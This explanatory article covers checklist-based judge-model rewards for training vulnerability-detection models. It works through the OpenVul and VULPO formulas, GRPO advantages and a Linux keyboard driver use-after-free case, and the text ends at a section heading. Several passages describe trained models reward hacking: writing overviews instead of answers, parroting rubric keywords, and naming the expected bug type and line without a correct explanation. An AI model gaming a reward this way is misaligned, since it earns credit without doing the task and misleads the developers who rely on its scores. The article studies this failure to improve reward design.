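# Checklist rewards for model reasoning: grading verdict, cited evidence and mechanism with a judge model

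## Why a model's reasoning is graded by another model

A checklist reward is a training signal for a language model. A second language model checks the first model's written answer against a list of criteria, and a formula turns the result into a score that the first model is trained to increase. Developers use such rewards for answers that no program can mark, such as medical advice or an explanation of why a piece of software is unsafe. In one version, a model writes the checklist in advance from a known case, and the list covers the answer's verdict, the evidence it cites and the mechanism it explains. It is an open question whether a high score reflects correct reasoning, or whether an answer can earn one just by naming the expected problem and quoting the expected line.

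### Rollouts and relative scores

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model being trained, called the policy model, receives an input such as a mathematics problem and samples an output, called a rollout, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A scoring procedure assigns the rollout a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The reward is the only information the model gets about what counts as a good answer, so the model learns any errors in it.

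A raw reward means little by itself, since 0.6 may be poor on an easy question and excellent on a hard one. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, handles this with an extra "value model" that estimates how much reward to expect and is typically about as large as the policy model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each input the policy model produces a group of rollouts, 64 in that paper's own training, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and r stands for all the rewards in its group, the advantage of that rollout is

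Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Take four rollouts with rewards 1, −1, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the good rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58.

The division removes the effect of the gap's absolute size, so rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 yield the same four advantages as the example above. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. Training therefore depends on how the reward separates rollouts for the same input. When nothing else distinguishes the rollouts in a group, a slight preference for the wrong feature can have as much influence as a strong one. In the basic form of the method, every token in a rollout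 receives the same advantage, so a sound step and a mistake in the same answer are reinforced or discouraged equally.

### What a program can and cannot score

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a program can often score the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, the model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known solution. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. A further reward, weighted equally, covered the response's layout. With these rewards alone, an early version of the model raised its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

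Neither rule checks the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right number through a bad argument gets the full reward. DeepSeek accepted this because it had observed that large-scale training tends to exploit the weaknesses of neural reward models, which are networks trained to predict how good an answer is. It therefore kept them out of reasoning tasks. It did use them for general requests, where it had no rule to apply, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

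Comparing text with a reference answer is an unreliable way to grade a model's reasoning. Two correct explanations of the same software defect may share hardly any words, while a wrong explanation may match a correct one almost word for word and differ only in which variable it calls unchecked. Human experts could do the grading, but training needs scores for many thousands of rollouts. The usual substitute is a judge model, a language model that receives the output with marking instructions, and often a reference answer, and returns a score. Because this score is used in the reward, the judge's mistakes become errors in the reward.

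### Vulnerabilities and their paper trail

Vulnerability detection is a good place to study judged explanations because the right answer is usually on record. A vulnerability is a software defect that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash a machine or read private data. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program keeps a public catalogue of them. Each entry contains an identifier, a brief description and references such as advisories, according to the program's *About CVE Records*. A separate taxonomy, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies defects by type in a hierarchy. For example, "use after free" (CWE-416) and "double free" (CWE-415) are two ways of mishandling memory that a program has already released, and both belong to a broader type, CWE-825.

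Developers also record the repair in a commit, a unit of code change with a message describing the change. The patch diff lists the lines the commit removed, marked with a minus sign, and the lines it added, marked with a plus sign. Together, the CVE description, commit message and patch diff make up a reference item, the known case against which a judge can compare a model's analysis.

CVE-2024-46769, a defect in a Linux driver, is one such case. The driver calls devm_kasprintf, which reserves memory for a piece of text and returns a pointer to it. When memory runs out, the function returns NULL, a pointer to nothing. The vulnerable code stored the result without checking it, so using the pointer later could crash the system during device setup. The vulnerability's type is "NULL pointer dereference" (CWE-476), which this driver shares with many other programs. The root cause, the actual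 defect in this code, is the missing check after the devm_kasprintf call.

Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, explain that having a program test a claimed vulnerability by triggering it rarely works at the scale of a training run, because vulnerabilities are hard to reproduce and depend on specific software versions, so working test environments are scarce. They instead used written records of vulnerabilities, with a training set of 15,594 code samples in C and C++. Earlier projects had mostly rewarded only the label, vulnerable or safe.

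*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset that includes 5,480 pairs of functions, each with one version from before a security fix and one from after it. Security fixes are often tiny, perhaps a larger buffer or one added check, so the two versions look nearly the same. PrimeVul includes only pairs whose versions share at least 80% of their text. A model that has merely learned what risky code tends to look like will give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong. PrimeVul's pair-wise measure gives credit only when both labels are right. Researchers still use the pairs for this purpose, most recently in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026).

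Labels based on commits and public vulnerability descriptions can also be wrong. Many older datasets labelled every function changed by a security commit as vulnerable, even when the change was only tidying up. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* reports that the accuracy of "vulnerable" labels in automatically labelled datasets ranges from 25% to 60%. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable only if it is the only one the commit changed or if the public description points to it. In manual checks, these two rules were 86% and 92% accurate, respectively. The records show that a patched function no longer has the known vulnerability, but it may contain others that nobody has reported.

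A program can still mark part of an analysis without running any code. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) computes a reward by comparing a model's verdict and CWE class with stored labels, and its cited evidence with stored points in a graph of the code's structure. This reward takes little compute and is always the same for the same output, but it does not cover the model's explanation of how the defect works. To score that as well, Li and colleagues gave a judge model a checklist on verdict, evidence and mechanism.

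### How criteria became rewards

The simplest way to use a judge model is to ask it for one overall score for each answer. In July 2025, two groups separately published an alternative in which a model first writes criteria for each prompt and the judge then scores answers against them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. For each prompt, a strong OpenAI model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) received the question and a good reference answer, then wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each with a level of importance. For a medical question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, the most important criteria are that the response applies the right formula for the bicarbonate dose and that it recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. A less important criterion is that it explains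 why doctors begin with only a partial correction.

They tried two ways of turning such a list into a reward. Under explicit aggregation the judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. An answer that meets one essential and one optional item but misses an important one thus scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Under implicit aggregation the judge sees the whole list and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighing to the judge.

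The policy model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained with GRPO on 16 rollouts per prompt. Implicit aggregation did best. Compared with training on a judge's overall score without any criteria, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because it is graded by matching the answer option, and the gain there was smaller.

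A follow-up experiment on HealthBench helps show where the improvement came from. Training on a plain overall mark gave a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer without criteria gave 31.7%, and using criteria a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Criteria written from the reference answer gave 35.9%, about the same as criteria written by humans (34.8%). The reference answer or the criteria alone therefore added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. The levels of importance seem to have contributed little, since in another comparison a version without them scored 38.8% and the full design scored 37.2%.

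*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no reference answers. The researchers started from 130,000 instructions that users had given to chatbots. Four small models of different sizes answered each instruction. A larger model then read these answers and wrote yes/no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100, to cover the ways a response could fail. The judge scored every item 25 times and took the average. Where a short program could settle an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result counted as well. The researchers trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of a better and a worse response collected beforehand, rather than with GRPO.

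Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback was the only method in the comparison that improved an already capable model on all five benchmarks. It raised the score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the score from 78.1 to 76.1, which is fairly direct evidence that the checklist caused the improvement.

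Like the checklists of Gunjal and colleagues, vulnerability checklists are derived from a known solution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses "rubric" for any structured set of evaluation criteria, which includes a checklist for one vulnerability. According to the survey, developers have also used rubrics in the training or data preparation of large commercial models, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, although they have only partly documented this.

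### Reward hacking and surface matching

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. Viswanathan and colleagues saw this in their first experiments, when models trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The overview apparently satisfied enough items to score well. The researchers then gave every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the response address the request directly and contain no off-topic material.

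Surface matching is narrower. An answer earns credit for naming the expected type of problem or quoting the expected code, without a correct explanation. Suppose an analysis of the Linux driver names a NULL pointer dereference and quotes the line that calls devm_kasprintf, but blames a faulty device pointer that another function passed in. The type and line are right but the mechanism is wrong, so a programmer who followed the analysis would add a check in the wrong place and leave the defect unfixed. Shan and Shao describe a cruder form, in which a model repeats a rubric's keywords ("I have ensured safety") without doing the work they describe.

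A model can do surface matching without any training on a checklist, because some vulnerability types are common enough to guess. Li and colleagues mention buffer overflow, writing past the end of a reserved block of memory, as a likely guess. Training makes the problem worse if the judge accepts such answers. When the mistaken analysis of the driver gets the same reward as a correct one, GRPO assigns both the same advantage and makes both more probable. If mistaken analyses are also easier to produce, they will appear in more of the rollouts and receive more of the reinforcement, at which point surface matching has become reward hacking.

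## How a known vulnerability becomes a checklist and a score

How easily an analysis can earn credit through surface matching depends on the checklist's contents and how its results become a score. In OpenVul, the training framework from Li and colleagues, a model reads the reference item behind each code sample before training and writes three checks. During training, the judge model marks every rollout against these checks, and a formula converts the marks into a reward. The paper's appendices contain the prompts for writing the checks and marking the rollouts.

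The policy model receives one C or C++ function and related code, such as type definitions and called functions, but not the reference item or the checklist. It must analyse the function step by step, list any vulnerabilities with their CWE numbers, and end with a fixed label for "vulnerable" or "safe".

### A use after free in a keyboard driver

CVE-2023-1079 is a vulnerability in the Linux driver for Asus keyboards. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2025), a companion paper on a related training method, uses it as a case study. When a user changes the brightness of the keyboard's backlight, the function `asus_kbd_backlight_set` stores the new value and calls `schedule_work(&led->work)`, which queues a job for the kernel, the core of the operating system, to run slightly later. The job relies on a block of memory called `led`. If someone unplugs the keyboard, the kernel may release that memory before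 the job runs, and the job then uses memory that no longer belongs to it.

The vulnerability is a "use after free" (CWE-416). According to NIST's *CVE-2023-1079 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use a malicious USB device disguised as an Asus product to trigger it and corrupt memory with data they choose.

Borrello (2023), in *[PATCH v4 5/5] HID*, repaired the driver by replacing one line in this function:

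```
-  schedule_work(&led->work);
+  asus_schedule_work(led);
```

The replacement is a new function. It takes a lock, so that no other part of the driver can interfere, and then runs these lines:

```
+  if (!led->removed)
+      schedule_work(&led->work);
```

The flag `led->removed` records that the driver has started to shut the device down. After the fix, the driver stops queuing jobs once removal has begun. Borrello also deleted an older check of the same flag from the function that runs the job. That check came too late, because the memory holding the flag could already have been freed when the job ran.

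### Writing the checks

The model that writes the checklist receives the function and its surrounding code, the CVE description, the commit message and the patch diff. The input also specifies whether the code is the vulnerable or the fixed version, since each version gets its own checklist. The model returns three short statements in a fixed format, one per dimension.

For vulnerable code, the verdict check requires the analysis to report the vulnerability's type. Li and colleagues specify that the analysis passes this check even if it also lists other types. The evidence check requires the analysis to cite a particular snippet as the source of the problem, and this snippet must come from the lines that the patch removed. The reasoning check requires the analysis to explain the trigger condition, for example that an input can be longer than the buffer that receives it.

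For fixed code, an analysis passes the verdict check if it finds no vulnerability, or only vulnerabilities of a different type from the old one. It passes the evidence check if it cites a safeguard in the lines the patch added, and the reasoning check if it explains why the patch prevents the problem.

The checklists below for the keyboard driver are illustrative. They follow the OpenVul prompts, but they are not output from OpenVul.

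| Dimension | Vulnerable version (illustrative) | Fixed version (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The analysis reports a use after free in `asus_kbd_backlight_set`. | The analysis finds no vulnerability, or its findings do not include a use after free. |
| Evidence | The analysis cites `schedule_work(&led->work)` as the problem. | The analysis cites `if (!led->removed)` as a safeguard. |
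| Reasoning | The analysis explains that the function queues the job without making sure the device is still present, so the job may run after the kernel has released `led`. | The analysis explains that the driver checks for removal under a lock and does not queue the job once removal has begun. |

Choosing the snippet takes some judgement. The removed lines include the old check of `led->removed` and the call to `schedule_work`, and it is the call that causes the bug. If the model picked the old check, the evidence item would be impossible to satisfy from the code alone, because that check is in a different function from the one under analysis.

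The snippet also appears in the fixed code, because Borrello's patch moves the call `schedule_work(&led->work)` into the new function and puts a condition in front of it. An analysis that quotes the call has found the right place but may still misidentify the problem. Of the three checks for the vulnerable version, only the reasoning check covers the missing condition.

Some patches only add lines, which may be enough when the defect is a missing check, as in the driver that did not test for a NULL pointer. The prompt for vulnerable code still requires a snippet from the removed lines and offers no alternative. A capable model would presumably choose the line that needed the check, but this is a guess.

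The checklist writer also has information that the policy model lacks. In the VULPO paper, Li and colleagues print the input for the vulnerable driver. The related code in that input includes neither the definition of the `led` structure nor the routine that removes the device, so nothing in it shows that a `removed` flag exists. A reasoning item that required the analysis to mention this flag would penalise the model for lacking information it was not given. The illustrative item instead refers to the device's presence, which a careful reader can work out from the function.

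### Marking an analysis

During training, the judge receives the finished checklist and the policy model's analysis. Unlike the checklist writer, it does not get the code, the CVE description or the patch diff. For each dimension it writes a brief justification and then selects an option. The options for vulnerable code are:

| Dimension | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
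| Verdict | Names the target type, whatever else it lists | No such option | Does not name the target type |
| Evidence | Quotes the snippet, or a version with the same meaning | Cites the right variable or the logic around the snippet, or quotes a very large block that includes it | Cites no specific code, or the wrong code |
| Reasoning | Explains both the root cause and the consequence | Describes the general issue, such as an unsafe copy, but lacks technical details | Gives a wrong or generic explanation |

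The evidence options are the same for fixed code, except that the snippet is now the safeguard. For reasoning, an analysis gets full credit if it explains why the code is safe, partial credit if it only vaguely acknowledges that the code is safe, and none if its logic is wrong or it claims that the code is unsafe. This last rule can conflict with the verdict check. An analysis that finds a different vulnerability in the fixed code passes the verdict check, because the reference item cannot rule out other defects, but may get no reasoning credit because it claims that the code is unsafe.

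Li and colleagues' checklist gives the vulnerability type in words, and the judge decides whether the analysis matches its meaning. For a separate reward that compares CWE numbers, they used a fixed rule. When the recorded type is use after free (CWE-416), that rule accepts CWE-416 and its parent CWE-825, but not a broader class such as CWE-119. The VULPO paper gives a reason for avoiding the numbers: people often assign them by hand, and the recorded number may be less specific than a correct answer. For instance, a model may report a stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) where the record has "access of memory location after end of buffer" (CWE-788).

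Scoring the reasoning also requires judgement. A description of the "general issue" earns half the credit and a "generic" explanation earns none, but the prompt gives only a two-word example of a general issue. The checklist item's template has room only for a brief statement of why the vulnerability exists, whereas an analysis must give both the cause and the consequence for full credit. If the item is vague, such as "a length check is missing", the judge can't tell which length or which check is meant because it doesn't have the diff.

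The VULPO paper includes an analysis of the vulnerable keyboard driver by a model trained with VULPO. This analysis would probably get full marks on the illustrative checklist. It names a use-after-free, cites the call to `schedule_work`, and explains that the driver queues the job without making sure `led` will still exist when the job runs, so the job may access freed memory.

One part of the analysis is wrong, however. It says the code has no mechanism, such as cancelling the job, to deal with the device's removal, and the model's reasoning recommends that the driver cancel the job when the device goes away. Before the repair, the driver's removal routine already set the `removed` flag and then called `cancel_work_sync`, which cancels the job, as shown in a set of patches for version 6.1 of the kernel from Ghinea (2023), in *[PATCH 6.1 1/2] HID*. The remaining gap was that a later change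 of brightness could queue the job again.

The model could not see the removal routine, so the mistake is understandable. But a programmer who followed the recommendation would add a cancellation that already exists and leave the vulnerability in place. The analysis would still pass the reasoning check, which covers the missing safeguard and its consequence but not other statements about the mechanism.

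### From marks to a reward

OpenVul combines the marks in a weighted sum:

R = 0.4·r₁ + 0.2·r₂ + 0.4·r₃

The verdict score r₁ is 1 if the verdict is correct and −1 if it is not. The evidence score r₂ and the reasoning score r₃ are each 1 for correct, 0.5 for partially correct and 0 for incorrect. An analysis of the keyboard driver that gives the right type, the right snippet and a partially correct explanation thus receives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8.

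Li and colleagues justify the weights by reporting that many model analyses named the right type but did not find the relevant code, and that some found the code but still had the wrong root cause. This is a good reason to score the three separately, but a weaker one for these particular weights, which count the type as much as the explanation even though the type is what models most often get right on its own.

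They also describe the verdict as a "correctness gate". The evidence and reasoning scores are there to separate better from worse analyses among those that name the right type, so an analysis with the wrong type should get nothing for them. The printed OpenVul formula does not include this condition. The later version of the VULPO paper does. In OpenVul's symbols, its formula is

R = 0.4·r₁ + 1(r₁ > 0)·(0.2·r₂ + 0.4·r₃)

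where 1(r₁ > 0) equals 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. VULPO also subtracts 0.2 when an output breaks the required format.

With the gate, an analysis with the wrong verdict always receives −0.4, and one with the right verdict receives between 0.4 and 1.0. The gate would give −0.4 to the analyses in which, according to Li and colleagues, some larger models called the vulnerable keyboard driver safe because it sets the brightness value under a lock.

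The gate matters most when an analysis explains the bug well but gives it an unexpected name. The keyboard bug depends on the timing of two events, so a programmer might reasonably call it a "race condition", which is a separate type in the CWE list (CWE-362). An analysis could use this name and never mention a use after free, yet cite the right call and explain the problem fully. If the judge marks the type as wrong, the reward is −0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 without the gate but −0.4 with it, the same as for an analysis that found nothing. Training with only OpenVul's printed formula would therefore use a different reward from the one its text describes.

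Li and colleagues call this a process reward because it considers the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But the judge scores the analysis as a whole rather than step by step, so GRPO still reinforces sound and faulty steps alike.

### The root-cause reward

The main alternative in OpenVul is the root-cause reward, which Li and colleagues call "reasoning-based". It is 1 if the root cause in the analysis matches the reference item and −1 otherwise. This reward needs no checklist, because the judge receives the analysis and the raw reference item and answers one question, whether the analysis is correct.

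For vulnerable code, the analysis is correct only if it calls the code vulnerable and explains the recorded root cause. It may also list other vulnerabilities. If it calls the code vulnerable for the wrong reason, the judge selects "partially incorrect", and if it calls the code safe, the judge selects "incorrect". Both labels give a score of −1.

Suppose an analysis of the keyboard driver names a use-after-free and quotes the call to `schedule_work`, but attributes the bug to two parts of the kernel changing the brightness value at the same time. The root-cause reward is −1, but the checklist reward is 0.6 even if the judge gives no credit for the reasoning.

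For fixed code, the root-cause reward is the more lenient of the two. An analysis gets 1 if it reports no vulnerabilities, even without explaining why the code is safe, or if it reports vulnerabilities with a different root cause. In an example from Li and colleagues, the repaired defect was an out-of-bounds access, meaning a read or write outside the memory reserved for it, and the analysis reports an out-of-bounds access in another place. The judge should treat these as different vulnerabilities. An analysis gets −1 only if it reports exactly the same root cause.

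When the code has been fixed, the checklist gives a reward of 0.4 for just stating that it is safe. To earn the other 0.6, the analysis must identify the safeguard and explain it. The checklist can also be stricter about false alarms than the root-cause reward. Its verdict item refers to the type of the original vulnerability, so a report of an unrelated use after free in the fixed keyboard driver might fail it but would pass under the root-cause reward. These differences affect half of the training samples, because the dataset consists of pairs of vulnerable and fixed versions.

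Under the root-cause reward, the judge has to interpret the patch diff again for every rollout, and it can easily get this wrong. Li and colleagues warn in the prompt that the code under analysis does not yet contain the fix shown in the diff. With a checklist, a model interprets the diff once, and the judge applies the result to every rollout. Li and colleagues expect this to make the grading less random. However, the judge can no longer consult the record when an analysis raises something the checklist does not cover.

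They also argue that the checklist can distinguish between analyses that reach the same conclusion. This matters under GRPO when every rollout for a sample explains the right root cause. The root-cause rewards are then all equal and the policy model learns nothing from them, but checklist rewards may still differ, so training can continue. Whether this is useful depends on what the differences are. One rollout may have explained the consequence more fully than another, or it may just have quoted a line that the other described in words.

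### An earlier version of the reward

The first version of VULPO, from 2025, used a reward that falls between these two designs. No model wrote checklists in advance. The judge received the raw reference item and marked each analysis on general criteria, which were the same for every sample:

- **Correctness** was worth 0.6 or −0.6. For vulnerable code, the analysis had to identify the code as vulnerable and explain the recorded root cause.
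- **Location** was worth up to 0.2, depending on how closely the analysis pointed to the lines that the patch removed or added.
- **Relevance** was also worth up to 0.2, depending on how well the explanation agreed with the CVE description or, for fixed code, the commit message.

An output in the wrong format lost 0.2. The judge also compared the policy model's reasoning with its final answer, because some models concluded in their reasoning that the code was safe and then answered that it was vulnerable. An output that contradicted itself this way received the lowest score on every dimension.

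Li and colleagues decided against negative scores for location and relevance. Some CVE descriptions and commit messages are incomplete or contain irrelevant material, and a judge that relies on them may mark down a good analysis. A checklist that a model writes from these records has the same problem. OpenVul's evidence and reasoning scores also never go below zero.

The first version differs from the later design mainly in its correctness criterion. In the first version, an analysis with the right type but the wrong root cause failed on correctness and received −0.6. Under the later checklist, the same analysis passes the verdict check and has a positive reward before the judge scores its explanation. The explanation makes up more of the total in the later design (0.4, compared with 0.2 for relevance), but it no longer determines whether the reward is positive or negative.

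VULPO also adjusted the rewards for difficulty. It gave more weight to vulnerable samples, because a model can often be right about fixed code just by reporting nothing. A second weight depended on how many of a sample's rollouts were correct. It was 1 when half were correct, rose towards 3 as fewer were, and fell to 0 when all were. VULPO then subtracted the group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, did not divide by the standard deviation. As a result, a reward difference of 0.1 for location had much less influence than a difference of 1.2 for correctness.

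### Models, costs and audits

In OpenVul, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes the checklists, scores the rollouts and, by default, evaluates the trained models. The policy model is Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it learns from example analyses by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The first version of VULPO instead used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for both training and evaluation.

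GPT-OSS-120B does all three jobs, so if it misreads a certain kind of patch, it may write a faulty checklist, accept analyses that share the error, and later count them as correct in the evaluation. OpenVul reduces this risk by using the root-cause question and the raw reference item in its default evaluation, so a faulty checklist does not carry over into the test results. Li and colleagues also repeated the final evaluation with a judge from another developer, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

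They mention that the checklist reward requires people to design the rubric by hand and that generating a checklist for every sample takes significant computation. They do not quantify either, but the number of model calls gives some idea of the computation. The 15,594 training samples need one checklist each. With eight rollouts per sample, as in VULPO's experiments, one pass through the samples requires about 125,000 calls to the judge, which the root-cause reward also requires. Writing the checklists would therefore add about one call for every eight in the first pass, and later passes could reuse them. For comparison, the GRPO training took about 384 GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran).

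Li and colleagues left a sensitivity analysis of the checklist reward to future work, so it is unclear how much the results depend on choices such as the weights. They made the root-cause reward their default because it balances performance against setup effort.

They report no human audit of the generated checklists, so it is unknown how often a checklist contains the wrong snippet or an explanation that the patch does not support. Their manual checks covered other parts of the project. Two of them inspected the related code for 400 samples and found it more than 95% accurate, and they also verified judges' decisions on 400 analyses.

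The effect of such errors would depend on which dimension they affected. Suppose the evidence item for the keyboard driver contained the wrong line. If none of the rollouts cited that line, they would all lose the same 0.2, which GRPO would cancel out by comparing rollouts within the group. If a few did cite it, training would reinforce them for citing irrelevant code. An error in the verdict item would be worse, because the gate would give −0.4 to every analysis with the correct type, however good its explanation, and at least 0.4 to any analysis with the checklist's mistaken type.

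## What the scoring formula pays for naming and quoting

OpenVul's formula assigns a fixed reward to every combination of marks, so anyone can calculate how much an analysis gains by naming the right type and quoting the right line. The results below are calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment. They assume that the judge follows its prompt exactly and that the gate applies, so an analysis with the wrong type gets no reward for evidence or reasoning.

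### Rewards for six kinds of analysis

For example, suppose the checklist for the Linux driver bug CVE-2024-46769 requires a NULL pointer dereference as the type, the call to `devm_kasprintf` as the evidence, and an explanation that the driver never checks whether this call returned NULL.

| Analysis of the vulnerable driver | Verdict | Evidence | Reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the code safe or names another type | −1 | not counted | not counted | −0.4 |
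| Names the type and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Names the type and quotes the call, but blames a faulty device pointer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Names the type and quotes the call, but explains the problem only in general terms | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Names the type and explains the missing check fully, but does not cite the expected code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Names the type, quotes the call and explains the missing check fully | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

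The analysis that gives the device pointer as the cause is a surface match and gets a reward of 0.6. Rewards range from −0.4 to 1.0. Naming the type and quoting the line account for 1.0 of those 1.4 points, and the explanation accounts for the other 0.4.

Two different analyses both score 0.8. A programmer could repair the driver from the full explanation, but perhaps not from the general one. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it treats them the same. In a weighted sum, an exact quotation can make up for half of an explanation. Researchers have tried to prevent this kind of substitution with other scoring rules.

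The tie is less common than the table may suggest. It is hard to explain a missing check without mentioning the variable involved, and mentioning the right variable earns half the evidence credit under the judge's prompt, which would raise the full explanation's score to 0.9. The tie mainly affects correct analyses that rely on a different line.

### Advantages in a group of eight

Suppose seven of eight rollouts for the driver score −0.4 and the eighth, a surface match, scores 0.6. The average is −0.275 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the surface match has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65.

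A fully correct analysis in its place would also get +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its larger lead. When one rollout in a group of G outscores the others and the others tie, its advantage is √(G − 1), whatever the size of the gap. Li and colleagues do not specify which form of the standard deviation they use. The form that divides by G − 1 would give both analyses 2.47 instead.

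The root-cause reward scores the two cases differently. The surface match gets −1, the same as the seven wrong analyses, so every advantage is zero and the policy model learns nothing from the group.

The table below gives the advantages for several groups. Wrong answers ("wrong") get a reward of −0.4, surface matches ("match") get 0.6, and complete answers ("full") get 1.0.

| Group of eight | Checklist: wrong | Checklist: match | Checklist: full | Root-cause: match | Root-cause: full |
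|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 match | −0.38 | +2.65 | – | 0 | – |
| 7 wrong, 1 full | −0.38 | – | +2.65 | – | +2.65 |
| 6 wrong, 1 match, 1 full | −0.57 | +1.32 | +2.08 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 3 wrong, 1 match, 4 full | −1.27 | +0.27 | +0.88 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 matches, 6 full | – | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

A surface match scores 1.0 more than a wrong analysis and 0.4 less than a full one. It therefore has a positive advantage whenever the number of wrong rollouts is more than 0.4 times the number of full ones. The advantage can be positive, though small, even when half the group is fully correct. The risk of reinforcing surface matches is greatest on hard samples, where most rollouts are wrong and few or no rollouts score higher than the match.

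Li and colleagues report that their training data is heavily skewed towards hard samples. They also tested a version of the policy model that had learned from example analyses but had no reinforcement learning. For about 65% of the test pairs, none of its eight attempts was right about both the vulnerable and the fixed version.

Surface matches need not dominate permanently. If a group of eight rollouts has seven surface matches and one full answer, the full answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each match gets −0.38, so training favors the full answer. But this only happens when the group contains a full answer. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being full, a group of eight contains at least one about 8% of the time. If all eight are surface matches with the same score, every advantage is zero and the group does nothing to improve the policy model's explanations.

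There is also a case for giving partial credit on hard samples. An analysis that names the right type and quotes the right call is more useful to a programmer than one that calls the driver safe, even if its explanation is wrong, but the root-cause reward gives both −1. Under the checklist, the policy model can learn to identify the right call. That may make a correct explanation more likely later, though we can't tell from the arithmetic alone.

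### The fixed version as a counterweight

The training data also limit the gains from surface matching, because each vulnerable function is paired with its fixed version. A policy model that names a vulnerability type and quotes a risky call out of habit will probably do so for both.

Suppose seven rollouts for the fixed driver call it safe without further detail and get 0.4 each, while the eighth still reports a NULL pointer dereference and blames the device pointer. The verdict item for fixed code refers to the old type, so the eighth rollout gets −0.4, which gives it an advantage of −2.65. This penalty is the same size as the gain for the same analysis of the vulnerable version.

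The root-cause reward has no such penalty and accepts reports of a different root cause, so all eight rollouts get 1. The checklist rewards a surface match on vulnerable code and penalizes it on fixed code, while the root-cause reward is neutral in both groups.

The policy model can gain on both versions only by responding to a difference between them, and in this driver the only difference is the added check. This is probably the best argument that the checklist discourages blind naming and quoting. But the gain and the penalty balance only when the two groups have a similar make-up. A model could also detect that a check is absent and still explain the consequences wrongly, or learn a cruder cue, such as treating functions with many checks as safe.

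### Leaving out the division

VULPO does not divide by the standard deviation when it computes advantages. In the group with seven wrong rollouts, a surface match then has an advantage of 0.875, and a full answer in its place would have 1.225. The match gets about 71% as much reinforcement as the full answer, whereas under standard GRPO it would get the same amount.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general effect of the division for all-or-nothing rewards. If the policy model succeeds on a share p of its rollouts, the division gives a small improvement in p a weight of

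w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

when groups are large. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Without the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the weight is 1 at every success rate. Dividing therefore puts extra emphasis on very easy samples and on very hard ones, and the hard ones are where surface matches gain most.

Li and colleagues give a somewhat different reason for leaving it out of VULPO, arguing that it may amplify easy samples too much and suppress hard ones. The derivation supports them on easy samples but suggests that very hard ones are amplified rather than suppressed.

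VULPO's extra weights for difficulty and for vulnerable code also restore some of the emphasis on hard samples. If a rollout counts as correct when it passes the verdict check, both weights multiply the 0.875 for the surface match. The same mistake on the fixed driver gets an advantage of −0.7. Its difficulty weight is lower because most of that group is correct, so the gain and the penalty no longer balance.

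Leaving out the division doesn't help when full answers are common, either. In the group with six full answers and two matches, the advantage of a match goes from −1.73 to −0.3. VULPO's formula separates matches from full answers better on hard samples but discourages matches less on easy ones.

### A verdict check that asks only for the type

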